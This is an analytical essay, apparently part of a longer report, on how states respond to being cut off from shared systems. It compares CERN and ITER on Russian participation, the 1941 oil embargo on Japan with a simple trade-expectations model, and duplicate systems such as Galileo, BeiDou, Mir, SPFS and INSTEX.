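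Israel's close military relationship with Washington and its advanced electronics industry probably helped it secure this independence, and other buyers cannot easily copy either. The independence did not come from a high investment level, because Israel was never one of the eight development partners. Israel still helps pay for the American center that prepares mission data, and it needs spare parts from abroad. A cutoff would leave it with more usable software than other countries would have, but a lack of parts would eventually ground its jets too.

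## Why CERN ended cooperation with Russia and ITER did not

Turkey lost its place in the F-35 program despite its work on the jet. Russia makes parts for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, and is still a full member almost five years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in 2024 in response to the same invasion.

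CERN's member states pay for its accelerators and govern it through a Council. ITER's seven members are China, the European Union (through its nuclear body, Euratom), India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They are building a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas at about 150 million degrees so that atomic nuclei fuse and release energy.

### CERN's decisions from 2022 to 2024

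Russia was an observer at CERN, like the United States and Japan, and never a member state. It could attend some Council meetings but not vote. Its institutes took part in experiments under a cooperation agreement, the most recent dating from 2019. Such agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives notice at least six months before they expire.

The CERN Council held an emergency session on March 8, 2022, twelve days after the invasion and, according to Euronews (2022), at the request of Ukrainian scientists. Ukraine had been an associate member since 2016. The Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with the country. The resolution (CERN, 2022) needed the votes of two-thirds of the member states, or 16 of 23. This threshold was not hard to reach, since all 23 had just voted at the United Nations to condemn the invasion, according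 to CERN's *Two Hundred and Sixth Session of the Council* (2022).

In June 2022, the Council announced that it intended to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse in 2024 (CERN Courier, *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus*, 2022). Fabiola Gianotti, CERN's director-general at the time, told Research Professional News that the Council was condemning the invasion while "leaving the door ajar" for later collaboration. The war continued, and the Council confirmed its decision in December 2023 (CERN, 2023). Cooperation with Belarus ended on June 27, 2024, and with Russia on November 30.

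The long notice period softened the effects of ending cooperation. In March 2022, about 1,200 of CERN's roughly 18,000 researchers (nearly 7 percent) had links to Russian institutions, according to LatestLY's *Atom-smashing CERN lab ratchets up measures against Russia*. In September 2024, a CERN spokesman said fewer than 500 would have to stop (Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*). Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) explains that people who already had passes could work until the last day, but CERN issued no new ones to staff of Russian institutions. Russian physicists employed by institutes in other countries could stay, so part of the decline is probably due to people changing employers.

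CERN also lost money and equipment, though not enough to stop its work. According to news reports in 2024, Russia's share of the running costs of the main collider's experiments was about 4.5 percent, and replacing what Russia had promised for the collider's next upgrade would cost about 40 million Swiss francs. CERN shut the collider down in June 2026 to begin that upgrade without the Russian institutes. The upgrade will take about four years.

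### The exception for Dubna

CERN kept some ties to research in Russia through its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an intergovernmental organization in Dubna, north of Moscow. In March 2022, the CERN Council suspended JINR's observer status, joint events and participation in each other's scientific committees, according to the European Physical Society's *CERN Council takes further measures in response to the invasion of Ukraine* (2022). But when the agreement came up for renewal in January 2025, CERN let it continue.

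Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) called JINR "the focus of both hope and controversy". Supporters of CERN's decision argued that the institute belongs to several countries, not just Russia, and that CERN should keep one channel open, as it had during the Cold War. Ukraine, which had left JINR, objected that the institute is in Russia, gets most of its budget from the Russian government and has links to the local arms industry. Ukraine had no vote because it was an associate member of CERN.

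The Council could have ended this agreement as easily as the one with Russia, since ending either only required giving notice before it expired. So a body that condemns a government may still choose not to cut off an institute that the government largely funds, even when it has the legal power to do so.

### What the ITER Agreement allows

Russia is a full party to the treaty that established ITER, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). The treaty has an article on withdrawal but none on expulsion. Once it had been in force for ten years, any party except Euratom, the host, could give notice of withdrawal. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year, so a member that gave notice in March 2027 would leave at the end of 2028. That member would still owe its full share of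 the construction cost and, if it left after the reactor had started operating, its share of the dismantling cost.

The other six members cannot add an expulsion rule without Russia's consent, because an amendment needs a unanimous recommendation from the ITER Council and ratification by every party. Ending the treaty early also requires every party's agreement. Members that object to Russia could leave, but Euratom could not. If the United States, Japan and South Korea left, Europe would therefore have to run the project with Russia, China and India.

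General treaty law offers a narrow way around this. If one party seriously breaches a treaty, the others can agree unanimously to suspend it in their relations with that party. But a breach of the ITER Agreement would be hard to show because Russia has continued to deliver its parts, and China and India would have to support the suspension.

The other members cannot remove Russia from ITER, and the unanimity rules also give it a veto over the appointment of the director-general, the total budget, the division of costs and the admission of new members. Britain decided in 2023 not to rejoin Euratom's research program. It then considered a looser association with ITER, but any new formal relationship would need Russia's approval, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023).

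### Russia's parts

Europe covers about 45 percent of ITER's construction cost, and each of the other members covers about 9 percent. Members contribute mostly in kind, by supplying parts or services instead of money. Each member has its own companies and laboratories build its assigned components, then ships them to France.

This arrangement lets a government spend most of its contribution at home. Russia is supplying 25 systems, and more than 50 Russian institutes and companies have worked on them, according to Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026). The Russian state outlet reports that the greatest benefit to Russia has been a domestic industry making superconducting materials, which carry electricity without resistance. A new plant in Glazov can make 30 tonnes of superconductor a year (Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*).

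Olena Lapenko of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group objects to the same benefit. She argues that ITER gives Russia access to technology with possible military uses, and that some of the institutes involved also work for Russia's defense sector (Lapenko 2026, in *The unpeaceful atom*). Excluding Russia now would not undo that access, because the treaty gives every member an irrevocable, royalty-free license to use what the others invent for ITER in publicly funded fusion research.

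The largest Russian component, one of the six ring-shaped magnets that surround the reactor chamber, is nine meters across and weighs about 160 tonnes. It was due for delivery in the spring of 2022, but the invasion raised fears that it would be stuck in Russia. ITER already had an explicit exemption from EU sanctions, according to Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia*. The magnet left Saint Petersburg on November 1, 2022, and reached the site on February 10, 2023 (ITER (2023)).

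Other Russian parts include panels for the chamber's inner wall, switches and resistors that protect the magnets, and gyrotrons, which heat the gas with microwaves. Russia also makes the dome of the divertor, the component at the bottom of the chamber that takes the most intense heat. Europe and Japan make the rest of the divertor, according to ITER, so a missing dome could delay their work too.

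Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, acknowledged a "rough sea" during a visit to Russia in October 2024 but said the project would continue (AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea'* (2024)). Relations have since become closer. In June 2026, Barabaschi signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a leading Russian nuclear laboratory, on joint research and training (ITER (2026)). In July, Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, toured the site with a 20-person delegation that included the director of JINR (ITER (2026)). In early December, the Kurchatov Institute's president, Mikhail Kovalchuk, said it had been agreed that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management.

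### Why the outcomes differed

Leonid Khimchenko, deputy director of Russia's ITER agency, called ITER's lack of an expulsion clause the main difference from CERN, according to TASS's *West unable to exclude Russia from ITER project*. The European Commission took the same position in 2025, when members of the European Parliament asked how it would end dependence on Russia in ITER. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that a member could leave only by its own choice.

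The treaty explains why Russia is still formally a member, but it explains less about how closely the other members work with Russia. Under the treaty, no member has to transfer equipment or technology in violation of its own export laws, so the EU could have withdrawn the sanctions exemption and slowed the exchange of parts without expelling Russia. The treaty also did not require ITER to sign a new agreement with the Kurchatov Institute in 2026. Lapenko concludes that political will is the main constraint. She is right that Europe could have done more, but she does not discuss what Europe would have lost by doing so.

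How much losing Russia would harm ITER depends on how hard the Russian parts are to replace. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, said in December 2026 that nobody else supplies them and that if the expected deliveries did not come, "we will stop" (Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026)). He was speaking at a state-backed congress in Saint Petersburg and had good reason to praise his hosts. No other member has been assigned these parts, but Europe procured the other five ring magnets, all larger than Russia's, and Japan, Europe and India are also contributing gyrotrons. Other members could probably make most of what Russia makes, given several years and enough money.

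A delay of several years is a serious threat to a project as late and expensive as ITER. The F-35 program could replace its Turkish suppliers fairly quickly because it was mass-producing a finished design. ITER's components are made to order in tiny numbers and have to fit together, so a delay to one can hold up the others. CERN was in a much better position because its collider was already running and it could pay others to supply what Russia had promised.

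Sunk cost is a weaker explanation. ITER's members cannot recover the billions they have spent, whether or not Russia stays, but they can still lose the value of finishing the reactor. According to the European Parliament, Europe's ITER agency estimated in its 2021 accounts that meeting its own delivery obligations would cost €18.3 billion. A government with that much at stake may well tolerate an unwelcome partner that provides 9 percent.

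The two councils also differ in their politics. CERN's member states all condemned the invasion at the UN, whereas China and India, which sit on ITER's Council, abstained. Even under CERN's two-thirds rule, ITER's members might not have been able to expel Russia. Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea are four of the seven members, or 57 percent. They would have reached two-thirds only if votes were weighted by contribution, since together they pay about 73 percent of the cost.

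Public attention probably helped CERN act quickly. Ukraine had a formal place there, and its scientists asked for action within days. ITER attracted less pressure, although reporters did cover the magnet's departure in 2022 (*Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project*, 2022). As criticism grew, ITER expanded its cooperation with Russian institutes in the year after the questions in the European Parliament, which suggests that obscurity was not what protected Russia's position. In September 2026, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026) still described a debate about reducing Russia's role, with no decision.

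These two cases cannot show how much each cause contributed, because nearly all the causes favoured ending cooperation at CERN and continuing it at ITER. At CERN, Russia had no vote, no treaty right to stay and no contribution whose withdrawal could halt the work, and the Council's members agreed about the war. At ITER, Russia had all three, and the members disagreed about the war. The comparison does show that a joint scientific project can survive a war that divides its members, and that scientific cooperation does not by itself protect a country from exclusion. It gives no reason to think that either project restrained Russia, which invaded Ukraine while taking part in both.

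A third project, the FAIR particle accelerator under construction in Darmstadt, suggests that in-kind contributions alone offer little protection. Russia was a shareholder in FAIR and had promised to build components for it. German institutions froze the cooperation in 2022, and FAIR had to find other suppliers at extra cost. Germany pays for most of FAIR, so it needed other governments' consent less than Europe does at ITER. Russia has remained a partner in the International Space Station, as it has in ITER, and the station's Russian and American sections depend on each other.

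The protection Russia gets from supplying parts also shrinks with each delivery. It can no longer withhold the magnet it delivered in 2023, and it will have fewer components left to withhold each year. Its veto, however, will last as long as the treaty, until at least 2042. If the other members become less accommodating once the last Russian part is in France, that would be good evidence that they had needed the parts more than they had felt bound by the treaty.

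## How a cutoff can provoke an attack: the 1941 oil embargo on Japan

Japan responded to the loss of American oil in the summer of 1941 by going to war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. By contrast, Germany bought gas elsewhere after losing Russian supplies, and Turkey ordered other aircraft after its removal from the F-35 program. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States for years without attacking it, so dependence alone cannot explain the war.

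### From partial controls to a full embargo

Japan seized Manchuria, in northeastern China, in 1931 and began a full-scale war against China in 1937. *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024) traces this policy partly to army officers who had studied the First World War. One of them, Kanji Ishihara, concluded that Japan could survive a long war and a blockade only if it controlled the resources of the Asian mainland. But fighting in China increased Japan's need for American oil, and each new conquest brought further sanctions, which strengthened the case for the next conquest.

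The United States ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940 and began to license exports of aviation fuel and some scrap metal that July. After Japan allied with Germany and Italy in September, Washington stopped selling it scrap iron and later copper, but most oil continued to flow. *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*, a State Department memorandum by Charles Yost, described how loose the rules were. By the spring of 1941, the department had licensed about 9.2 million barrels of gasoline for Japan, more than twice what Japan normally imported in a year before the war. Most of it was good enough for military aircraft or could easily be made so.

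President Roosevelt allowed these sales because he thought an embargo would drive Japan to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. He told the Japanese ambassador this on July 24, 1941, according to the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (1941). He also offered to seek an international guarantee of French Indochina's neutrality if Japan kept its forces out. Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina the next day.

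On July 26, Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Japanese buyers then needed a license to export oil and a permit to pay for it with frozen dollars. Roosevelt called this a "noose around Japan's neck" and planned to "give it a jerk now and then", according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). On July 31, Under Secretary of State Sumner Welles proposed limiting oil sales to 1935–36 quantities and excluding anything suitable for aviation fuel. Roosevelt wrote "SW OK. FDR" on the proposal (*The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*). Newspapers reported the same policy, including the Nelson Evening Mail in *No Oil for Japan* (1941).

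In practice, Japan received no more oil. On August 7, the Treasury Department (1941) sent the State Department a procedure that allowed payment permits for oil with an export license. But the procedure did not settle whether Japan could use its frozen accounts while it had money elsewhere, so a buyer could get a license and still be unable to pay. A three-person committee decided such questions while Roosevelt was meeting Winston Churchill off Newfoundland and the secretary of state was on vacation. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, dominated the committee and wanted a "bullet-proof freeze" (The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*). Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, which closed off the Dutch East Indies as an alternative supplier.

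Historians disagree about how deliberate the embargo was. 안 (2024), in *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지*, describes two standard accounts in which Roosevelt meant to keep selling Japan some oil. Irvine Anderson attributes the cutoff to bureaucratic confusion, while Jonathan Utley attributes it to Acheson acting on his own. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and part of a long-standing American strategy. Roosevelt's note of July 31 is strong evidence that he did not order a complete cutoff at first. But he learned of it after returning from Newfoundland and let it stand, so confusion cannot explain why it lasted. Whatever the cause, Japan's leaders faced a total embargo that the president had not announced.

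### How long the oil would last

In 1940, the United States supplied 76.7 percent of Japan's imported petroleum and the Dutch East Indies 14.6 percent, according to Okazaki and Okubo. Imports made up about 90 percent of Japan's oil, so the two suppliers together provided about 82 percent of it.

On June 27, 1941, the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that his sources put Japan's oil stocks at between 6 million and 10.8 million tons, and he thought the higher figure more likely (*Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024)). Japan was using about 5.94 million tons a year (5 million of crude oil and 0.94 million of gasoline). If Japan kept producing a tenth of that at home and imported nothing, its stocks would shrink by about 5.35 million tons a year. They would last about 13 months by the low estimate and about 24 by the high one.

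A war would use the oil faster. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough to fight for a year and a half. On September 6, the head of Japan's Planning Board, Teiichi Suzuki, warned that liquid fuel stocks would "reach bottom by June or July of next year" even with strict limits on civilian use. In November, General Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, said in two years Japan would have no petroleum for military use.

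These estimates put pressure on the Imperial Conferences, the meetings at which ministers and military chiefs obtained the Emperor's approval for major decisions. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, gives the following sequence:

| Imperial Conference in 1941 | Decision | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| July 2 | Expand southward, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States | None |
| September 6 | Negotiate while preparing for war | Early October for progress in the talks, and the end of October for military readiness |
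| November 5 | Make two final proposals to Washington | November 25, later moved to November 29 |
| December 1 | Go to war | December 8, Japanese time |

The deadlines came long before Japan would have run out of oil because it needed fuel to capture more. By the attaché's higher estimate, a year of waiting would have used up half the stocks. If that also halved Nagano's figure of 18 months of fighting, the fleet would have had only enough fuel to fight for about nine months.

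Oil was the most urgent reason for Japan to act soon, but not the only one. The naval balance was also turning against Japan. Record reports that Japan's naval tonnage was 70 percent of America's in late 1941, and that Japan expected this to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Morton adds that Japanese planners thought that by March 1942 their attack would be extremely hazardous, if not impossible. They also wanted to finish conquering Malaya by spring in case the Soviet Union attacked Manchuria.

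### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that peace depends on how much trade a state expects in the future. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review roundtable, he accepts part of both older views. Trade can give a state a reason to keep the peace, as Angell hoped, but dependence can also make it feel vulnerable. Which effect is stronger depends on whether its leaders expect access to continue. A state may therefore attack while trade is still high if it expects to lose that trade, or keep the peace while trade is low if it expects trade to grow.

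A simple calculation captures the idea. Let T be the value of continued access, C the value of waiting if the state is cut off, and A the expected value of attacking. Let p be the chance, as the state's leaders see it, that access will continue. Waiting is then worth pT + (1 − p)C. If C is below A and A is below T, attacking looks better when

p < (A − C) / (T − C)

Suppose T is 100, C is 20 and A is 40. The threshold is 20/80, or 0.25. If leaders think access has a 30 percent chance of continuing, they should wait, because waiting is worth 44. If they think the chance is 20 percent, waiting is worth only 36 and attacking looks better.

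More valuable trade makes peace more likely. If T doubles to 200, the threshold falls to about 0.11. A more painful cutoff makes peace less likely, and if C falls to zero, the threshold rises to 0.4. A state with good substitutes might have a C of 40 or more, and would then gain nothing by attacking even if it were certain to be cut off. The same comparison applies to a state that fears exclusion from a joint AI project.

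The formula assumes that the state must choose now and cannot attack later. If Japan could have waited to see whether the oil returned and attacked just as effectively if it didn't, waiting would always have been better, because even the worst outcome would have been worth 40. A preventive attack, one made because the attacker expects to be worse off if it waits, therefore makes sense only if a later attack would be worth less than an immediate one. If a later attack would be worth 30, a state that waited and was cut off could get 30 instead of 20, and the threshold would fall from 0.25 to 0.14. Japan's shrinking oil stocks and the American shipbuilding program made a later attack much less attractive.

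Japan's leaders disagreed about several of these values. On November 30, former prime minister Fumimaro Konoe asked why Japan could not continue "with broken economic relations but without war". Tojo replied that this would lead to "gradual impoverishment", which means he put C lower than Konoe did. A paper for the September 6 conference predicted that if Japan made concessions, the United States would demand more, which implies a low p. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, doubted A. He had warned in 1940 that although he could "run wild" for six months or a year, he had no confidence in a longer war.

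Yamamoto was right about A. Japan captured the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies within months but could not bring enough of the oil home. In October 1941, its military predicted that it would lose 200,000 to 250,000 tons of merchant shipping per quarter. In the third quarter of 1943, Japan lost more than 600,000 tons of cargo ships alone, mostly to American attacks at sea. If attacking is really worth less than enduring the cutoff, a well-informed government should not attack at any value of p.

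Copeland's theory has a weakness, because historians can rarely measure p and may be tempted to infer it from the decision to attack. Japan's conference records reduce this problem, since they contain predictions leaders made before the war. But those leaders had reason to exaggerate the danger when arguing for a policy they already favored.

### Other explanations for the war

The most serious obstacle to an agreement was the war in China. Washington wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina before it would restore trade. In October, Konoe urged Tojo, then the war minister, to give way temporarily, but Tojo refused and Konoe resigned. This demand lowers T in the formula, because Japan could regain access only by giving up most of what it had won since 1937. If T falls from 100 to 60 with the other values unchanged, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5. For officers who thought withdrawal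 worse than a lost war, T was below A, so no promise of oil would have been enough.

The two governments could not settle because of the demand over China, and the embargo made Japan's leaders feel they had to decide within months. In late November, American officials drafted a temporary agreement. Military leaders in Washington supported it because they wanted time to prepare, but Roosevelt and Secretary of State Cordell Hull dropped it after China protested. Japan's planners thought their attack would be close to impossible by March, so even a truce of a few months might have prevented it.

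Japan's alliance with Germany seems less important. It convinced many Americans that Japan was part of a worldwide threat, and German victories encouraged Japan to expect that it could easily conquer Europe's Asian colonies. But in November 1941, Japan offered to interpret its obligations under the alliance independently, and it did not tell Hitler about its plan to attack Pearl Harbor. Japan was less willing to compromise over China.

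Domestic politics and the army's ideas explain more. The historian Michael Barnhart argues in *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) that officers who wanted economic self-sufficiency drove Japan into conquests that increased its dependence and eventually led to war. This is close to the cycle that Okazaki and Okubo describe. Barnhart's account also makes Japan partly responsible for its low expectations of trade, which Copeland's theory can make look imposed from outside. The army's political power then made compromise harder. As Record notes, the army had never properly assessed the United States as an enemy and left that to the navy, whose leaders were reluctant to say the war was unwinnable.

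Japan accepted the risk of war at the conference of July 2, three weeks before the freeze. This is the best evidence against giving the embargo too much weight, but Japan had not yet decided to fight. After the freeze, Nagano still advised the Emperor to abandon the German alliance and reach an agreement with Washington. By September 6, he was arguing that war was necessary and should come soon.

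The political scientist Scott Sagan rejects the common view that Japan acted irrationally, and in a passage quoted by Record he describes its decision as "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". This challenges the American assumption that a weaker country would not start a war it was likely to lose. Acheson thought that "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. He may have been right about the likely result, but he overlooked how bad the alternative looked to Japan's leaders.

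American deterrence also failed. Roosevelt kept the fleet in Hawaii from 1940 and later sent bombers to the Philippines, but he never told Japan plainly that an attack on British or Dutch colonies would mean war with the United States. Record argues that these forces were too weak to frighten Japan but close enough for Japan to attack first. Their presence helps explain why Japan struck American territory even though the oil it wanted belonged to the Dutch. The Japanese navy believed that Britain and the United States would fight together and did not want to leave American forces beside its supply routes.

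That belief may have been Japan's worst mistake. In a Gallup poll reported in February 1941, only 39 percent of Americans supported risking war to keep Japan out of Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. If Japan had attacked only the European colonies, Roosevelt might have struggled to persuade Congress to declare war. The embargo can explain why Japan wanted another source of oil, but the decision to attack Pearl Harbor also depended on what Japan believed about American policy.

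### Sanctions, self-sufficiency and conquest between the wars

Other countries besides Japan tried to protect themselves from a cutoff by taking territory. The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that interwar governments remembered the Allied blockade of the First World War. He puts the number of civilians it killed in Germany and Austria-Hungary at 300,000 to 400,000, according to a review published by the CIA. The League of Nations, founded after that war, could call on its members to impose similar economic pressure in peacetime. The League's supporters hoped this threat would deter aggression, but Mulder finds that it also gave some states a reason to prepare for a blockade.

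Nicholas Mulder calls this fear "blockade-phobia", a term quoted in the review *Nicholas Mulder, The Economic Weapon*. Germany took notice when the League imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935 for invading Ethiopia. In ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, Mulder describes a German plan to become independent in fuel within 18 months and ready for a war of conquest within four years. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* describes a wider pattern in which states prepared for a loss of trade by conquering resource-rich neighbors.

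Japan fits this argument fairly well. Its planners studied the sanctions on Italy and worried that private American boycotts would lead to official ones. But Japanese officers had wanted a self-sufficient empire since the 1920s, and the League imposed no sanctions after Japan invaded Manchuria. Fear of a future blockade mattered from the beginning, and actual sanctions later made that fear more urgent. Germany and Italy also had ideological reasons for conquest, so sanctions probably hastened expansion more than they caused it.

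Economic pressure also worked without provoking a war. Tocqueville 21's *Economic Sanctions and the Backlash to Liberal Internationalism* lists Yugoslavia and Greece in the 1920s among Mulder's successful cases. Yugoslavia had sent troops into Albania, and Greece into Bulgaria, and both withdrew under threat of sanctions. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Mulder adds that in 1940 Britain and the United States helped persuade General Franco not to join Germany and Italy by threatening Spain's oil supply.

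All three countries were weak, so an attack on the states threatening them had little chance of success. Keeping access also required much smaller concessions than those demanded of Japan. Greece had to leave territory it had occupied for only a few days, and Spain had to stay out of a war it was too exhausted by its own civil war to fight. Spain could also expect its oil to keep arriving if it stayed neutral, whereas many Japanese leaders thought one concession would lead to another.

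Stronger states have also accepted cutoffs without attacking. When Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States in October 1973, American officials discussed seizing oil fields but did not do so. Oil companies redirected supplies from elsewhere, and the producers lifted the embargo in March 1974. In 2022, Germany could replace most of its Russian gas, and attacking a nuclear-armed supplier would have been disastrous. In both cases C was fairly high, and in Germany's case A was extremely low. Japan, by contrast, had few substitutes for American oil, weakly defended oil fields within reach, and a military advantage that was disappearing.

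## When states build duplicate systems, and how well these work

Japan could not replace American oil in 1941, so its leaders had to choose between painful concessions and war. A state that fears a cutoff can try to avoid that choice by building a duplicate system in advance, a second network or facility that lets it survive exclusion from the first. A duplicate reduces what the state would lose by leaving the shared system, but the state has to pay for it every year, whether or not a cutoff comes.

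### When a duplicate is worth its cost

A duplicate pays for itself if

q × L > c

where q is the yearly chance of a cutoff, L is the loss the duplicate would avert, and c is its yearly cost. Suppose, as an invented example, that L is €100 billion and c is €1.5 billion. If q is 2 percent, the duplicate averts an average loss of €2 billion a year and is worth building. If q is 1 percent, it averts only €1 billion a year and is not. The break-even chance is 1.5 percent.

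A poor substitute averts only part of the damage. If this reduces L to €60 billion, the break-even chance rises to 2.5 percent. Everyday use lowers the break-even chance. If a system also brings its owner €0.5 billion a year in ordinary benefits, its net cost is €1 billion, and with the original L the break-even chance is 1 percent. No government can estimate the chance of a cutoff that precisely, so two governments with the same budget figures could reasonably make different decisions.

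The rule also leaves out threats that succeed without anyone being cut off. A state with no alternative may give up something valuable to keep its access, and a duplicate system can spare it that concession. But a duplicate can take years to build, and a rival that sees its leverage disappearing may use it before the duplicate is ready.

States have built duplicates for navigation, space research and payments:

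| System and owner | Main reason for building it | Time needed | Cost | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo (EU) | Dependence on the American GPS | 14 years to first services (2002–2016) | About €10 billion by 2020 | Billions of phones |
| BeiDou (China) | Dependence on GPS | 26 years to global service (1994–2020) | About $10 billion, by press estimates | Phones, vehicles and the armed forces |
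| Tiangong (China) | A national space program shut out of the International Space Station | 12 years (2010–2022) | No full public figure | Permanent crew |
| Mir (Russia) | Sanctions in 2014 | Less than 2 years to the first cards | No full public figure | 75 percent of Russian card operations |
| SPFS (Russia) | Threat of exclusion from SWIFT in 2014 | Less than a year | No full public figure | Nearly all domestic bank messages, but few foreign users |
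| CIPS (China) | Wider use of the yuan | About 3 years (2012–2015) | No full public figure | 210 direct participants |
| INSTEX (ten European states) | Return of US sanctions on Iran in 2018 | 14 months from founding to first deal | Very small | Closed in 2023 |

The payment systems took much less time to build than the satellites, but several are still little used abroad. A bank messaging system is useless to a bank whose partners have not joined, whereas Galileo works for a European driver even if no other government supports it.

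### Systems that one state can build alone

The US military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The EU agreed to fund Galileo in 2002 so that Europe would not depend on a foreign military's decisions. Private companies were supposed to pay for much of it, but they could not agree on terms, and the EU took over the whole cost in 2007. For 2021 to 2027 it budgeted about €9 billion for Galileo and a smaller companion system. That is about €1.3 billion a year, close to the figure in the invented example above.

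Modern receivers combine signals from several satellite systems, so people could start using Galileo without giving up GPS. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their devices used other satellites instead. Galileo could provide the same backup if GPS became unavailable.

China began BeiDou, its satellite navigation system, in 1994. Retired Chinese officers later blamed a GPS disruption for missiles that went astray near Taiwan in 1996, but nobody has confirmed this, and the project was already under way. China also tried to share a system, promising €200 million in 2003 for Galileo, Europe's equivalent. The Europeans kept China out of the most sensitive work, and China went on to build its own global network.

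The EU later excluded Britain from part of Galileo. Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion by the time it left the EU, but the EU then barred it from developing the encrypted signal reserved for governments. Britain considered building its own satellites for an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion but dropped the plan in 2020. It still had access to the military GPS signal, so a British system would have protected against a much smaller loss.

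China had planned a space station since 1992 and approved the current one, Tiangong, in 2010. A year later, a US law called the Wolf Amendment barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special permission. Tiangong is often described as a response to that law, but the law probably strengthened China's case for independence more than it created it. By the end of 2022, China had launched and assembled three modules, which it could operate without a foreign partner.

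A state can also get a domestic payment system adopted by requiring people to use it. In March 2014, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks because of American sanctions. Russia set up its own card operator that year, and the first Mir cards followed in December 2015. According to DL News, adoption was slow until a 2017 rule required public-sector employers to pay wages through Mir. Bank of Russia's *National Payment System* (2026) reports 493.9 million cards issued by April 2026, several times the country's population.

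Mir had only 25.7 percent of the Russian market at the end of 2021, according to Interfax's *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%* (2026). When Visa and Mastercard left Russia in March 2022, their Russian cards kept working inside the country because the Mir operator was already processing those payments. This protected Russian shoppers before most of them had switched cards. By June 2026 Mir handled 75 percent of card operations. Some banks did not expect to finish replacing the old cards until 2030 (www1.ru, 2026).

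### Systems that need foreign partners

Outside Russia, Mir cards work fully in Belarus and two breakaway regions of Georgia, and to a limited extent in Cuba, Armenia, Vietnam and Tajikistan, according to www1.ru (2025). Several Turkish banks accepted the cards until September 2022, when the US Treasury warned that dealing with the Mir operator could expose them to sanctions. The banks stopped because access to dollars was worth more to them than business from Russian tourists.

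SPFS, the Bank of Russia's replacement for SWIFT messages, has the same problem. TASS reports that it carries more than 98 percent of bank messages inside Russia, where banks have had to use Russian systems since October 2023. TASS also reports that SPFS had 584 users at the end of 2024, only 177 of them foreign, from 24 countries. SWIFT has about 20 times as many users. A Russian bank excluded from SWIFT can therefore still reach every other Russian bank but very few of its former partners abroad.

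Sanctions discourage foreign banks from closing that gap. The EU restricted the use of SPFS in June 2024 and extended its payment bans to Mir in October 2025, according to Interfax headlines. A hub's owner can protect its position by punishing those who join the duplicate. This is much harder with navigation satellites, because a phone receives their signals without registering with anyone.

INSTEX failed even though rich governments backed it. Britain, France and Germany founded it in January 2019 to preserve some trade with Iran after the United States restored its sanctions. It was meant to let companies trade without sending money into or out of Iran. If a German company sold medicine to Iran and an Italian company bought Iranian pistachios, the Italian buyer would pay the German seller. A partner institution in Tehran would arrange for the Iranian medicine buyer to pay the pistachio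 seller.

INSTEX can offset payments only to the extent that trade is balanced. If Europe sells Iran €10 million of goods and buys €1 million, INSTEX can offset €1 million and needs another source of euros for the remaining €9 million. Europe stopped buying Iranian oil in 2019, so it sold Iran much more than it bought. INSTEX completed one transaction, for about €500,000 of blood treatment medication, in March 2020. Its ten shareholder governments voted to close it in March 2023.

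The governments blamed Iran for blocking every later deal, which FCDO's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023) calls a political decision by Tehran. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, whose author had helped propose such a company in 2018, agrees that Iran cooperated poorly but blames the Europeans more, because they invested very little, never arranged the euros needed to cover the imbalance, and had many finance officials who did not want to weaken American sanctions. The second explanation seems stronger, because Iran had little reason to take political risks for a channel this small.

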